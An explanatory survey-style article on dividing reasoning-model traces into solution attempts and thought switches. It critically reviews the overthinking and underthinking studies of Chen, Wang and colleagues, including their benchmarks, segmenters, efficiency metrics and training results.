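# Dividing Reasoning Traces into Solution Attempts and Thought Switches to Study Overthinking and Underthinking

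## Reasoning traces and the units they can be divided into

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length, in a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. Ordinary language models also produce intermediate steps, especially when a user asks for them (chain-of-thought prompting), but they rarely revisit them. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a simple arithmetic problem. GPT-4o followed one approach to its end and stopped, while R1 checked its result and tried other approaches. Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards traces that end in a correct answer. The trained model also determines how much to write and when to stop, which Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) call internal scaling in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling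 in Large Language Models*.

Since December 2024, researchers have divided reasoning traces into pieces and counted the pieces to measure two faults, overthinking and underthinking. Overthinking means using tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) on further solutions or checks that do not improve the answer. Underthinking means leaving a line of thought that would have led to the right answer, and then failing to reach that answer. Measuring either fault requires deciding where one solution or line of thought ends and the next begins.

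### What a trace looks like, and whose traces researchers can read

Special markers open and close the trace, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) lists different pairs for different models. The text between the markers is informal prose. R1 typically restates the problem, works out a first answer, returns to that answer one or more times with phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and then writes that it is confident. After the closing marker, it writes a tidy answer for the user. The text can be very long. In a sample from *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025), R1 averaged about 8,500 tokens and QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, averaged about 12,000. A trace does not necessarily describe the computation that produced the answer.

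OpenAI hides the raw reasoning traces of o1, the model that made this style of reasoning famous. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, explains the decision "not to show the raw chains of thought to users" by citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep an unaltered trace for monitoring. Users instead see a model-generated summary, which is no use for counting repeated checks because repetition is the first thing a summary drops. Studies with "o1-like" in their titles therefore measured open models, chiefly DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview (an early version of QwQ-32B), and their findings apply to o1 only by analogy.

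### The benchmarks

Most of the counting uses five sets of problems, here from easy to hard:

- ASDIV: 2,305 elementary-school word problems in English, with a grade level from 1 to 6 for each.
- GSM8K: grade-school word problems (1,319 in the test set) that take a short series of elementary calculations.
- MATH500: 500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects, at five levels of difficulty.
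- GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, an exam for strong high-school students. The 2024 set has only 30 problems, so researchers often pool several years.

Whether AIME 2024 is harder than GPQA Diamond depends on the model. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 scored about the same on both (73.3% on AIME and 73.2% on GPQA), while QwQ-32B-Preview scored clearly lower on AIME (46.7% against 59.6%). On the three easier sets, R1 already answers more than 96% of problems correctly. This makes them poor tests of ability but rather good for studying wasted text, because extra text can barely improve accuracy.

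### Why length alone misleads

The number of tokens in a reasoning trace doesn't show how much of it is wasted. Of two traces with 2,100 tokens each, one might hold a single derivation that needs every line, and the other a 300-token solution followed by six rechecks of 300 tokens each.

Real data also show that length can be a misleading sign of repetition. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted both tokens and complete solutions in responses to MATH500 problems. Token counts rose steadily with difficulty, but the models repeated solutions more on the easier problems. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions per response on levels 1 and 2 and 3.0 on levels 4 and 5, while R1's average fell from 4.6 to 3.9. In the paper's most extreme example, QwQ-32B-Preview answered the sum in the title with 901 tokens containing 13 solutions, although the first solution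 was already correct and took 39 tokens.

### From token to whole response

Five units recur in this literature, and in the usual picture each sits inside the next.

The token is the smallest unit of a reasoning trace, and the sentence is the next smallest. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) defend the sentence as a middle level because it is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning steps. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, using 20 of its responses to ten hard competition problems. The responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence.

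A thought is a stretch of trace that follows one line of reasoning, whether or not it reaches an answer. A thought switch is the point where the model leaves one thought and starts another. A solution is a part of the trace that explicitly reaches an answer to the whole problem; Chen and colleagues require only that the part contain an answer, right or wrong. The whole response is the trace together with the text after it. "Solution attempt" is a general term for the larger pieces, finished or abandoned, which are much longer than sentences. R1 averages 4.3 solutions and 2,704 tokens on MATH500, so a solution there is roughly 630 tokens long.

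Wang and colleagues define thoughts as steps within a solution. In their main example, a QwQ-32B-Preview response has 25 thoughts inside a single solution, which ends in a guess. On easy problems, however, one thought can contain several solutions.

### A worked example: the robe problem

Marjanović and colleagues print a full R1 trace for a GSM8K problem. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. The answer is 3. The trace falls into five stretches, and the table numbers the solutions and thoughts in it. In its numbering, a solution ends wherever the model reaches 3, and a new thought begins wherever the model writes "Alternatively".

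| Opening words | What the stretch does | Solution | Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay, so" | Restates the problem, halves 2, adds 2 + 1 and gets 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "Wait, let me make sure" | Rechecks what "that much" refers to; 3 again | 2 | 1 |
| "But, hold on" | Looks for another reading, finds none; 3 again | 3 | 1 |
| "Alternatively" | Tries "half of the total", rejects it on grammar; 3 again | 4 | 2 |
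| "I think I'm confident now" | Restates the sum and the answer | 5, or none | 2 |

The same few hundred words therefore contain two thoughts and either four or five solutions, depending on how the last row is counted. The closing stretch contains an explicit answer, so it counts as a solution under the wording of Chen and colleagues' definition. But it adds no new reasoning, so a segmenter (the rule or language model that determines where units end) could reasonably treat it as the end of the fourth solution. One could even count six, because Chen and colleagues define a solution as a part of the full generation, and R1 works the sum once more for the user after the closing marker.

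The thought count is firmer only if we trust the word "Alternatively", which appears once and so marks one boundary. In the third stretch, R1 already writes that "half that much" could mean half of something else, which is nearly the same doubt as the one about the total in the fourth. A reader who goes by meaning might put the switch at the third stretch. Another might find no switch, since every stretch comes back to 2 + 1. A longer list of marker words also changes the count. Adding "Wait" and "hold on" gives four pieces, and also adding "Hmm", which R1 writes three times without changing course, gives seven.

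These counts are all correct, but they measure different things. The solution count shows how often R1 arrived at an answer it already had, which matters for overthinking. The thought count measures changes of approach, which matter for underthinking.

### How researchers place the boundaries

The usual way to get finer units than these is to split the trace at blank lines. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) attributes this practice to the vast majority of work on reasoning steps. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses it too, but concedes that researchers have done little to validate it. Marjanović and colleagues inspected R1's traces by hand and found that its line breaks do not consistently match units of thought. The layout also reflects a model's tuning data, as *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) points out, so splitting at blank lines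 can produce coarse units for one model and fine units for another.

Figures in *TRACES* (2026) suggest a further problem with counting attempts by splitting traces at line breaks. This method gave the same 14-billion-parameter model 14 steps per trace on GSM8K, 95 on competition problems from the MATH collection, 187 on GPQA Diamond and 469 on AIME. The average step stayed between 28 and 39 tokens, about the length of a sentence. Counting these steps is therefore close to counting tokens, and it has the same weakness as a measure. Dividing traces into attempts requires another method, and researchers have tried three kinds of segmenter.

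**Marker words.** The simplest way to divide a trace is to search for words that often open a new thought or a check. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) cuts the trace at every marker on a fixed list and keeps the marker at the start of the new piece, so that the pieces join back into the original. If no marker occurs, the whole trace is one piece. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) first splits the trace at blank lines, then splits long paragraphs at sentences next to connectors such as "Wait", "So" and "Alternatively", and merges any piece under 12 words into the one before. Rules like these take little compute and give the same result every time.

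The results of dividing traces by keyword depend heavily on the keyword list. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) swapped one list for another, and the average rose from 22.5 to 33.5 segments per trace even though the reasoning was unchanged. Lists are also specific to a language, and probably to a model. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) built a separate list for each model and tested one of them on 545 GPQA traces, using the language model GPT-5 Mini's division as the reference. Of the segments produced with the list, 91.5% matched the reference, and almost all the rest were too coarse. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 Mini had also helped to choose the keywords, so the two divisions were not independent. The figure also measures agreement with a model rather than with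 human readers.

Both founding studies prompted a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to help divide the responses. Chen and colleagues used it to separate the solutions in each response. Wang and colleagues combined it with marker words. They collected expressions of switching from QwQ-32B-Preview's responses by hand, then prompted Llama to find every such expression in a response and classify it as a real change of thought or only a habit of style. This step could exclude the three instances of "Hmm" in the robe trace, whereas a word list containing "Hmm" would count them all.

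Using a model to segment traces is less reliable. *Reasoning Jury* warns that a model asked to segment a long trace places its boundaries differently from run to run and may alter the text as it copies it. To prevent such alterations, the prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires pieces that rejoin into the original, character for character. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) avoids copying altogether by giving the model the existing trace and having it generate only a decision about whether a boundary belongs at each point. Both methods protect the wording, but an exact copy is no evidence that the boundaries are in the right places.

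A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some researchers use these probabilities to find where the model is uncertain how to continue and start a new step there. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) takes the probability of each token the model wrote, given the question and the preceding text, and places a boundary wherever it drops below a threshold. The experimenter sets the threshold by choosing what share of tokens should count as breaking points, which in effect fixes the number of pieces in advance. Song and colleagues instead look for local dips in the smoothed log-probability. Dividing traces by probability requires no list of words and should carry over to other languages.

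However, uncertainty has many causes. Song and colleagues had to filter out dips at digits and single characters. *RREDCoT* (2026) points out that a model can be uncertain between two synonyms even when the choice doesn't affect the reasoning. *Believe Your Model* (2026) had to set a minimum length of 200 because cutting only at uncertain tokens produced very short pieces. Cutting at uncertain tokens also requires the model's probabilities, which a published transcript does not include.

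Song and colleagues are among the few to have compared two kinds of segmenter. They trained a model with a penalty on the number of segments, once with keyword boundaries and once with probability boundaries, and the results were nearly identical: 64.72% accuracy at 3,477 tokens per response against 64.91% at 3,415. The choice may matter little for a training penalty, which only has to push the model in the right direction. But the comparison doesn't show whether the two methods divide the traces in the same places, which matters for a study that reports the number of solutions or thoughts as its finding.

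## December 2024: counting complete solutions to measure overthinking

Chen and colleagues, at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, carried out the first study of this kind. They asked whether reasoning models use their extra tokens well, and suspected that they don't on easy questions. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the reasoning models gave the same answer as conventional ones but used 1,953% more tokens, or about twenty times as many. The study covers QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues describe as the only o1-like models with a visible long trace at the time. For the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, they changed "o1-Like LLMs" in the title to "Long Reasoning Models".

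To show that models overthink, the December 2024 paper claims that later solutions rarely make a response more accurate and often repeat a method the model has already used.

### Separating and grouping the solutions

After Llama-3.3-70B separates the solutions in a response, GPT-4o clusters them by reasoning strategy. The clustering prompt, reproduced in the appendix, lists five grounds for treating two solutions as different: a fundamentally different method (such as algebra instead of geometry), very different intermediate steps, different assumptions, greater generality, and being much simpler or more complex than the others. Applied literally, the last criterion could lead GPT-4o to count a two-line recheck as a new strategy, since a recheck is usually shorter than the derivation it repeats. To the extent that this happened, the study underestimates repetition.

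The paper does not include the prompt for separating the solutions, and Chen and colleagues do not report comparing either step with human readers. In the robe trace, the solution count depends on how one treats the closing text, but the first correct answer stays in the same place. Results that depend only on the first correct answer are therefore more reliable than the solution counts. Results about repeated strategies are the least reliable, because errors from both models affect them.

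Under this definition, an approach that the model abandons before reaching an answer doesn't count as a solution. Its text presumably becomes part of the next solution, so the "first solution" to a hard problem, such as one from a competition, can contain several false starts.

### More solutions on easier problems

Depending on the dataset, 76% to 80% of QwQ-32B-Preview's responses and 59% to 63% of R1's contained two to four solutions.

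Chen and colleagues conclude that the models produce more solutions for easier problems, but the differences between their three main datasets support this only weakly. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.5 solutions on ASDIV, the easiest, and 3.2 on MATH500, the hardest, while R1 averaged 4.5 and 4.3. On GSM8K, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.1 solutions, fewer than on the harder MATH500, which is the opposite of the claimed pattern.

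Comparing levels within MATH500 gives better evidence because its problems share a source and style. Both models averaged 0.7 fewer solutions on levels 4–5 than on levels 1–2. The two hardest benchmarks also fit the pattern, with QwQ-32B-Preview averaging 2.5 solutions on GPQA Diamond and 2.6 on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. So the trend seems real but modest, and the definition of a solution may produce some of it. A model that struggles with a problem abandons more attempts before they reach an answer, and these are not counted. Wang and colleagues found that the number of thoughts, which need not reach an answer, increases as MATH500 problems get harder.

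In their slides for the conference, Chen and colleagues support the same claim with "solution density", the number of solutions per 1,000 tokens. Density makes the difference look much bigger than the plain solution counts do, but the counts are fairer evidence. Dividing the averages gives about 4.7 solutions per 1,000 tokens for QwQ-32B-Preview on ASDIV and 1.3 on MATH500. Nearly all of that gap comes from the length of the solutions, which averaged roughly 210 tokens on ASDIV and 750 on MATH500. If a model wrote exactly three solutions to every problem, its density would still fall as the problems got harder, because a competition problem takes more text to solve than simple arithmetic.

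### How often the first solution is already correct

To find out whether later solutions improve accuracy, Chen and colleagues recorded which solution was the first correct one in every response that contained a correct answer. In more than 92% of these responses, the first solution was already correct, and it generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. On ASDIV, QwQ-32B-Preview's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the response.

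The 92% figure excludes responses that contain no correct answer. This hardly matters on ASDIV, where the models fail on about 3% of problems, but it would matter on a harder benchmark. QwQ-32B-Preview answered only 37.8% of the pooled AIME problems correctly, so a similar percentage there would cover only a minority of responses. The 92% therefore doesn't imply that a reasoning model's first answer is right nine times in ten.

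The conference slides give a lower figure of "more than 85%" for how often the first answer is already correct. Chen and colleagues don't state what this is a percentage of. They may have switched to counting all responses. QwQ-32B-Preview answered 93% of MATH500 correctly, and 92% of 93% is about 86%. But they may also have changed the data or the segmenter between versions.

The remaining cases, fewer than 8%, could still account for up to 7 points of QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on MATH500. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a conventional model that writes one solution and stops, scored 6 points lower on the same problems. Much of the reasoning model's advantage there could therefore come from the minority of responses in which it corrects itself.

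There is a more basic objection to reading the 92% as waste. Chen and colleagues have the answer key and the model doesn't. They can see afterwards that a second solution was unnecessary, but when the model finishes its first solution it has no such information, and a check that confirms a right answer looks just like a check that is about to catch a wrong one. A fair test would ask how many errors the checks catch for the tokens they cost, and whether the model checks more when it is more likely to be wrong. The solution counts by level suggest that it doesn't, since both models re-solve the easy problems more often. That is a better argument for overthinking than the 92% by itself. (Researchers examined directly whether later attempts change the first answer in October 2025.)

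One can also cut a trace short and see whether the model still gets the answer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports a test that kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace and added a cue for the model to answer immediately. More than 90% of the originally correct answers survived when 75% of the trace was kept, about three-quarters survived at 50%, and nearly half survived at 25%. Some wrong answers also became right, and earlier cuts corrected more of them. The paper concludes that later steps contribute little to correctness. That is fair for the last quarter of the trace, but one correct answer in four is a lot to lose by halving it. A cut at a fixed percentage may also fall in the middle of the first solution in one response and after the fourth in another, so the test cannot separate the value of repeated solutions from the value of finishing the first one.

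### Whether later solutions bring new strategies

Chen and colleagues anticipate an objection: solving an easy problem in several ways can deepen understanding and make a reasoner more flexible, so extra solutions may be useful even when the first was right. Their answer is to measure how often extra solutions really are different. For each position $m$ (second solution, third solution and so on) they calculate a distinctness ratio,

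$$\mathrm{Dis}^m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k^m$$

where $K$ is the number of responses that have an $m$-th solution, and $\tau_k^m$ is 1 if that solution's strategy has not appeared earlier in response $k$ and 0 if it has.

The first solution always counts as new. The ratio then drops sharply at the second solution, which has only a 50% chance of introducing a new strategy, according to Chen and colleagues' slides. It recovers somewhat at the third, and from the fourth onwards it is on average 11.5% lower than at the third. After reading some of the responses, Chen and colleagues attribute the dip to the model often rechecking its first solution by the same method in its second, and trying something new only in its third.

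That may well be right, but the dip has another possible cause. Each ratio is based on a different set of responses, because a response that ends after two solutions counts towards the second position but not the third. If many responses consist of only a solution and a quick recheck by the same method, they would lower the ratio at the second position but not at the third. The ratio could then rise at the third position even if no individual response followed the described sequence. Comparing the second and third solutions within the same responses would distinguish the two explanations.

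The distinctness ratio only partly addresses the objection. It shows that many later solutions repeat a method and so can add little to anyone's understanding. But it doesn't show that the new methods are useful, and repeating a method can still catch an arithmetic error. A different method is the better check when the approach itself might be wrong.

### Two measures of efficiency

Chen and colleagues turn each claim into a metric. Outcome efficiency measures how much of a response the model needed to reach its first correct answer:

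$$\xi_O = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_1\frac{F_1}{T_1} + \dots + \sigma_N\frac{F_N}{T_N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the response to problem $i$, and $F_i$ is the number up to the first correct answer. The factor $\sigma_i$ is 1 if at least one solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise, so a problem the model never solves contributes zero.

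Process efficiency measures how much of a response belongs to solutions with a new strategy:

$$\xi_P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{D_i}{T_i}, \qquad D_i = \sum_{m=1}^{M_i}\tau_i^m\,T_i^m$$

where $M_i$ is the number of solutions in the response and $T_i^m$ is the number of tokens in the $m$-th. Chen and colleagues leave out $\sigma_i$ on purpose, to keep diversity separate from correctness. A response that reaches a wrong answer by one method and stops has a process efficiency of 100%.

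QwQ-32B-Preview's response to "2 plus 3" contained 13 solutions, which GPT-4o sorted into seven clusters by strategy. Only the first solution in each cluster counts as efficient.

| Strategy | Solutions | Tokens in the first of them |
|---|---|---|
| Stating that 2 plus 3 equals 5 | 1, 6, 11 | 39 |
| Breaking the addition into smaller steps | 2, 5 | 109 |
| Counting objects | 3, 4 | 39 |
| Subtracting as a reverse check | 7 | 29 |
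| Solving a simple equation | 8 | 29 |
| Converting to binary or Roman numerals | 9, 10 | 19 |
| Considering modular arithmetic or programming | 12, 13 | 59 |

The first solution is already correct and takes 39 of the response's 901 tokens, so outcome efficiency is 4.3%. The seven counted solutions total 323 tokens, so process efficiency is 323/901, or 35.8%. The second figure is generous because the clustering treats checking a sum in another number system as a new strategy and counts its 19 tokens as efficient, though users are unlikely to want them.

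### Results on three datasets

Chen and colleagues compared the two reasoning models with two conventional ones.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Solutions | Tokens | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | Llama-3.3-70B | 95.6% | 1.0 | 166 | 95.6% | 100% |
| ASDIV | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 96.3% | 1.0 | 213 | 96.3% | 100% |
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
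| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3-70B | 92.6% | 1.0 | 220 | 92.6% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 95.8% | 1.0 | 317 | 95.8% | 100% |
| GSM8K | QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8% | 3.1 | 773 | 50.7% | 67.6% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.3-70B | 75.4% | 1.0 | 553 | 75.4% | 100% |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 86.8% | 1.0 | 593 | 86.8% | 100% |
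| MATH500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

The clearest result doesn't require dividing traces into solutions. On ASDIV, R1 used four times as many tokens as Qwen2.5-Math-72B and gained less than one point of accuracy. On GSM8K, QwQ-32B-Preview used more than twice as many and did slightly worse. But on MATH500, the extra tokens came with a gain of 6 to 10 points over the better conventional model.

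Process efficiency was between 62% and 71% for the reasoning models, so most of the text in an average response belonged to solutions with a new strategy. This is less extreme overthinking than in the 2 + 3 example. Outcome efficiency was lower, and at level 1 of MATH500 it was under 50% for both models.

The efficiency columns are less useful for comparing reasoning models with conventional ones. A conventional model writes one solution, so its process efficiency is always 100% and its outcome efficiency equals its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-72B's outcome efficiency of 96.3% therefore shows how often it was right, while QwQ-32B-Preview's 41.9% mostly reflects how much it wrote after first reaching the correct answer.

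### What outcome efficiency leaves mixed together

The same problem affects comparisons between datasets. A model can have a low outcome efficiency because it keeps writing after the right answer or because it never finds the right answer, and the metric adds the two together. QwQ-32B-Preview has almost the same outcome efficiency on MATH500 (52.3%) as on GPQA Diamond (50.9%). But on MATH500 it fell short of 100% by about 48 points, of which 7 came from wrong answers and 41 from text after the first correct one. On GPQA Diamond it fell short by 49 points, with 41 from wrong answers and only 8 from extra text. (These splits are approximate and treat accuracy as the share of responses containing a correct solution.)

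Dividing outcome efficiency by accuracy roughly estimates the average share of tokens that QwQ-32B-Preview used to reach the right answer on problems it solved. The share is about 43% on ASDIV, 56% on MATH500, 82% on AIME 2024 and 87% on GPQA Diamond. The true values are probably somewhat lower, because $\sigma_i$ is also 1 when the model reaches a correct answer and later abandons it. This is a particular concern with multiple-choice questions such as GPQA's, where a model can easily settle on the right option briefly. Even so, these estimates support Chen and colleagues' main claim better than their own metric does. Overthinking, meaning text after the first correct answer, takes up more than half of a typical response to an elementary problem and a small part of a successful response to a very hard one.

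Outcome efficiency also counts every token before the first correct answer as efficient. If QwQ-32B-Preview had produced 860 tokens of hesitation before answering that 2 plus 3 is 5, its outcome efficiency would have been close to 100%. The metric measures how far into a response the first correct answer appears, so a model can raise its score by taking longer to reach that answer.

A smaller distortion affects R1. $T_i$ covers everything the model produces, which would include the answer it writes for the user after the trace ends. R1's outcome efficiency would then be below 100% even if it solved each problem once and never checked its work. *THINK-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for the efficiency of reasoning models, uses nearly the same ratio but divides by reasoning tokens only. It still gives unsolved problems a zero, so its score also mixes accuracy with efficiency. Zhang and colleagues'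 survey restates both original metrics as measures of reasoning efficiency, alongside the later underthinking score.

Efficiency can also be measured without dividing responses into solutions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines it as total correct answers divided by total tokens, expressed per 1,000 tokens. Applied to the averages above, this gives about 4.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-72B and 1.3 for QwQ-32B-Preview on ASDIV, and 1.5 and 0.4 respectively on MATH500. A model can't raise its score by delaying its answer. But the measure favours a brief model that often fails over a thorough one that rarely does, and it doesn't show where in the response the extra tokens went.

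*Beyond Accuracy* also explains that it divides the totals instead of averaging each problem's ratio because an average gives short, lucky successes too much weight and doesn't correspond to what a user pays for. Outcome efficiency is an average of this kind. If a model first reaches a correct answer after 90 of 100 tokens on one problem and after 1,000 of 10,000 on another, its outcome efficiency is 50%, though those tokens make up only 11% of its total output. The 52.3% for MATH500 is therefore not the share of QwQ-32B-Preview's total output that was useful.

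### Training on shortened responses

If later solutions are unnecessary, a model should be able to learn to omit them without losing accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, the only o1-like model then available for further training. They sampled ten responses to each problem in PRM12K, a set of mathematics problems, and discarded the incorrect responses.

Before any training, the shortest correct response to each problem in these samples averaged 1,051 tokens and 2.5 solutions, while the longest averaged 2,259 tokens and 4.1 solutions. So the same model, on the same problems, could by chance reach the right answer with less than half as much text.

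Training the model to imitate its shortest responses (supervised fine-tuning) barely shortened its responses, reducing the average on MATH500 from 2,408 tokens to 2,360. Preference training, which uses pairs of responses and makes the model more likely to write the preferred one and less likely to write the other, worked better. When each pair consisted of the shortest response, which was preferred, and the longest, a method called SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) reduced the average to 1,872 tokens.

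Even the shortest responses contained repeated solutions, so Chen and colleagues cut them further, in three ways:

- **First correct solution:** keep the response only up to the first correct answer. The resulting examples averaged 1.1 solutions and 681 tokens.
- **First correct solution plus one reflection:** also keep the next solution that reaches the correct answer, so that the model doesn't lose the habit of checking (1.9 solutions, 879 tokens).
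- **Greedily diverse solutions:** keep adding solutions as long as they bring a new strategy (1.6 solutions, 857 tokens).

They then trained a separate model on each kind, again using SimPO with the longest response as the rejected example. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per response.

| Preferred examples | ASDIV | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.2%, 742 | 94.3%, 773 | 92.8%, 2,408 |
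| Shortest response | 96.6%, 511 | 94.2%, 554 | 92.4%, 1,872 |
| First correct solution | 96.7%, 271 | 94.8%, 326 | 91.8%, 1,016 |
| First correct plus one reflection | 96.6%, 382 | 95.1%, 417 | 93.2%, 1,331 |
| Greedily diverse solutions | 96.3%, 333 | 94.9%, 368 | 92.2%, 1,286 |

After training on first correct solutions, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 1.2 solutions on ASDIV and lost no accuracy. Its whole response was now 271 tokens long, about the length of its first solution before training (287 tokens). For elementary problems, this is strong evidence that the extra solutions were unnecessary. It is better evidence than the 92% figure because it comes from changing the model's behaviour rather than marking its responses afterwards.

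On MATH500, the version trained on first correct solutions lost one point. Chen and colleagues infer that harder problems may need more rounds of reflection, and they chose the version with one reflection, which scored 1.4 points higher, as their standard method. That choice is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The differences are five and seven problems out of 500, and the standard error of an accuracy around 92% on 500 problems is a little over one point. The original model's own accuracy differs by up to 0.7 points between the paper's two results tables, although the token counts are identical. The data are consistent with one check either helping on competition problems or making no difference.

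This standard method saves a smaller share of tokens on harder problems. It saved 49% on ASDIV, 46% on GSM8K and 45% on MATH500. (The paper's introduction gives 48.6% for MATH500, but that matches the ASDIV figures.) On GPQA Diamond it saved 33%, and accuracy rose from 58.6% to 59.1%. On the 90 pooled AIME problems, the average number of solutions fell from 2.6 to 1.6, but tokens fell by only 14%, from 5,880 to 5,070, presumably because most of the text on a hard problem comes before the first answer.

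Accuracy on the AIME pool stayed at 37.8%, or 34 problems out of 90. On AIME 2024 alone it fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a change from 14 correct answers to 13. A difference of one problem cannot show that later solutions are needed on hard problems. The unchanged score on the larger pool doesn't prove that they are unnecessary either, since 90 problems are too few to reliably detect a loss of several points.

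A training example cut at the first correct answer still includes any wrong solutions before it, so the model could learn to continue after a wrong answer as well as to stop after a right one. The trained model's behaviour is consistent with this. It averaged 1.4 solutions on MATH500, the hardest set, compared with 1.2 on ASDIV and 1.1 on GSM8K, whereas the original model had produced the most solutions on the easiest set. The experiment therefore supports dropping most confirmations of an answer, but it doesn't show that a model can always stop at its first answer.

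All of this training used one model and one set of mathematics problems, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) describes earlier work on overthinking as largely confined to science and mathematics. It extended the question to other domains, starting from a definition based on output length. Counting solutions is easiest when a problem has one short answer that a segmenter can recognise in the text, and many tasks outside mathematics have no such answer.

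Training on shortened traces can reduce accuracy. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports an experiment that deleted everything after an end boundary from the training traces for 150 problems. One version of the training shortened the model's reasoning by 23.1%, but accuracy on a held-out set fell 11 points from 84.5%. A softer version, which gave the later text less weight instead of deleting it, also failed to shorten reasoning much on that set without losing accuracy. On problems from the AMC, an easier high-school competition than AIME, the softer version shortened reasoning by 21.6% without losing accuracy. The training recipe differs from Chen and colleagues', so the comparison is loose, but here too the effect of cutting on accuracy depended on which problems were used to measure it.

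## January 2025: counting thought switches to measure underthinking

A month after the overthinking paper, Wang and colleagues asked whether the same models work on each idea for long enough. Several researchers, most of them at Tencent, worked on both papers. The earlier paper had found that models repeat finished solutions on easy problems. Wang and colleagues found that on hard problems, models often started one approach after another and finished none of them. They published the paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and they also replaced "o1-Like LLMs" in the title with "Long Reasoning Models".

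Wang and colleagues named the fault underthinking, a slightly misleading word because the responses are long. In their main example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 7,681 tokens without persisting with any one idea, and then guessed. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) instead uses the word for models that reason too little on hard problems, and measures underthinking by accuracy, without dividing the reasoning into thoughts. Wang and colleagues also apply the term to models that write "I give up" halfway through a word puzzle, a behaviour another team had observed.

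A model that switches thoughts often and then fails may have found the right idea and dropped it, or it may never have understood the problem and tried whatever approaches it could generate. Only the first case is underthinking, and counting switches can't distinguish it from the second, so the study also needed a way to judge the abandoned thoughts.

### Finding the switches

Wang and colleagues cut a response only where Llama-3.3-70B judged that a marker word opened a real change of thought. This check removes false switches, but it can't find a change of thought that has no marker. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SteadyThought*, from a geometry problem about regular polygons. The model got stuck on angles and arcs, then wrote "Let me think about the coordinates..." and started an algebraic approach. That sentence contains none of the marker phrases on their list, and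 they found the switch only because the model's uncertainty about the next token jumped there. A segmenter that misses such a switch merges two thoughts, so it reports fewer and longer thoughts than the trace contains.

The marker words also came from one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, but Wang and colleagues also used the method on DeepSeek-R1 and its earlier version, DeepSeek-R1-Preview. If R1 tends to use different words when it switches thoughts, part of any measured difference between the models comes from the choice of marker words. They report no comparison with human readers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

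### Why thought counts rise while solution counts fall

On MATH500, all three models produced more thoughts as the problems got harder, whereas Chen and colleagues had found fewer solutions on the harder levels. Both can be true of the same responses. R1's trace for the robe problem has at least four solutions but only two thoughts, while QwQ-32B-Preview's 7,681-token response has 25 thoughts and one solution, the guess at the end. On harder problems, the models spend less of the response confirming answers and more of it looking for one, so the solution count falls as fewer approaches reach an answer, and the thought count rises as more of them fail.

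Whether reasoning models make "more attempts" on easy problems or on hard ones depends on which of the two definitions of an attempt is used. A model could also underthink and overthink in the same response, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. For example, it could drop a good approach early, find the answer later and then check it six times.

Wang and colleagues interpret the rising thought count as a sign that models adapt their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. They may be right, but the number of tokens also rises, and a longer trace will contain more thoughts even if the model switches thoughts at the same rate per token.

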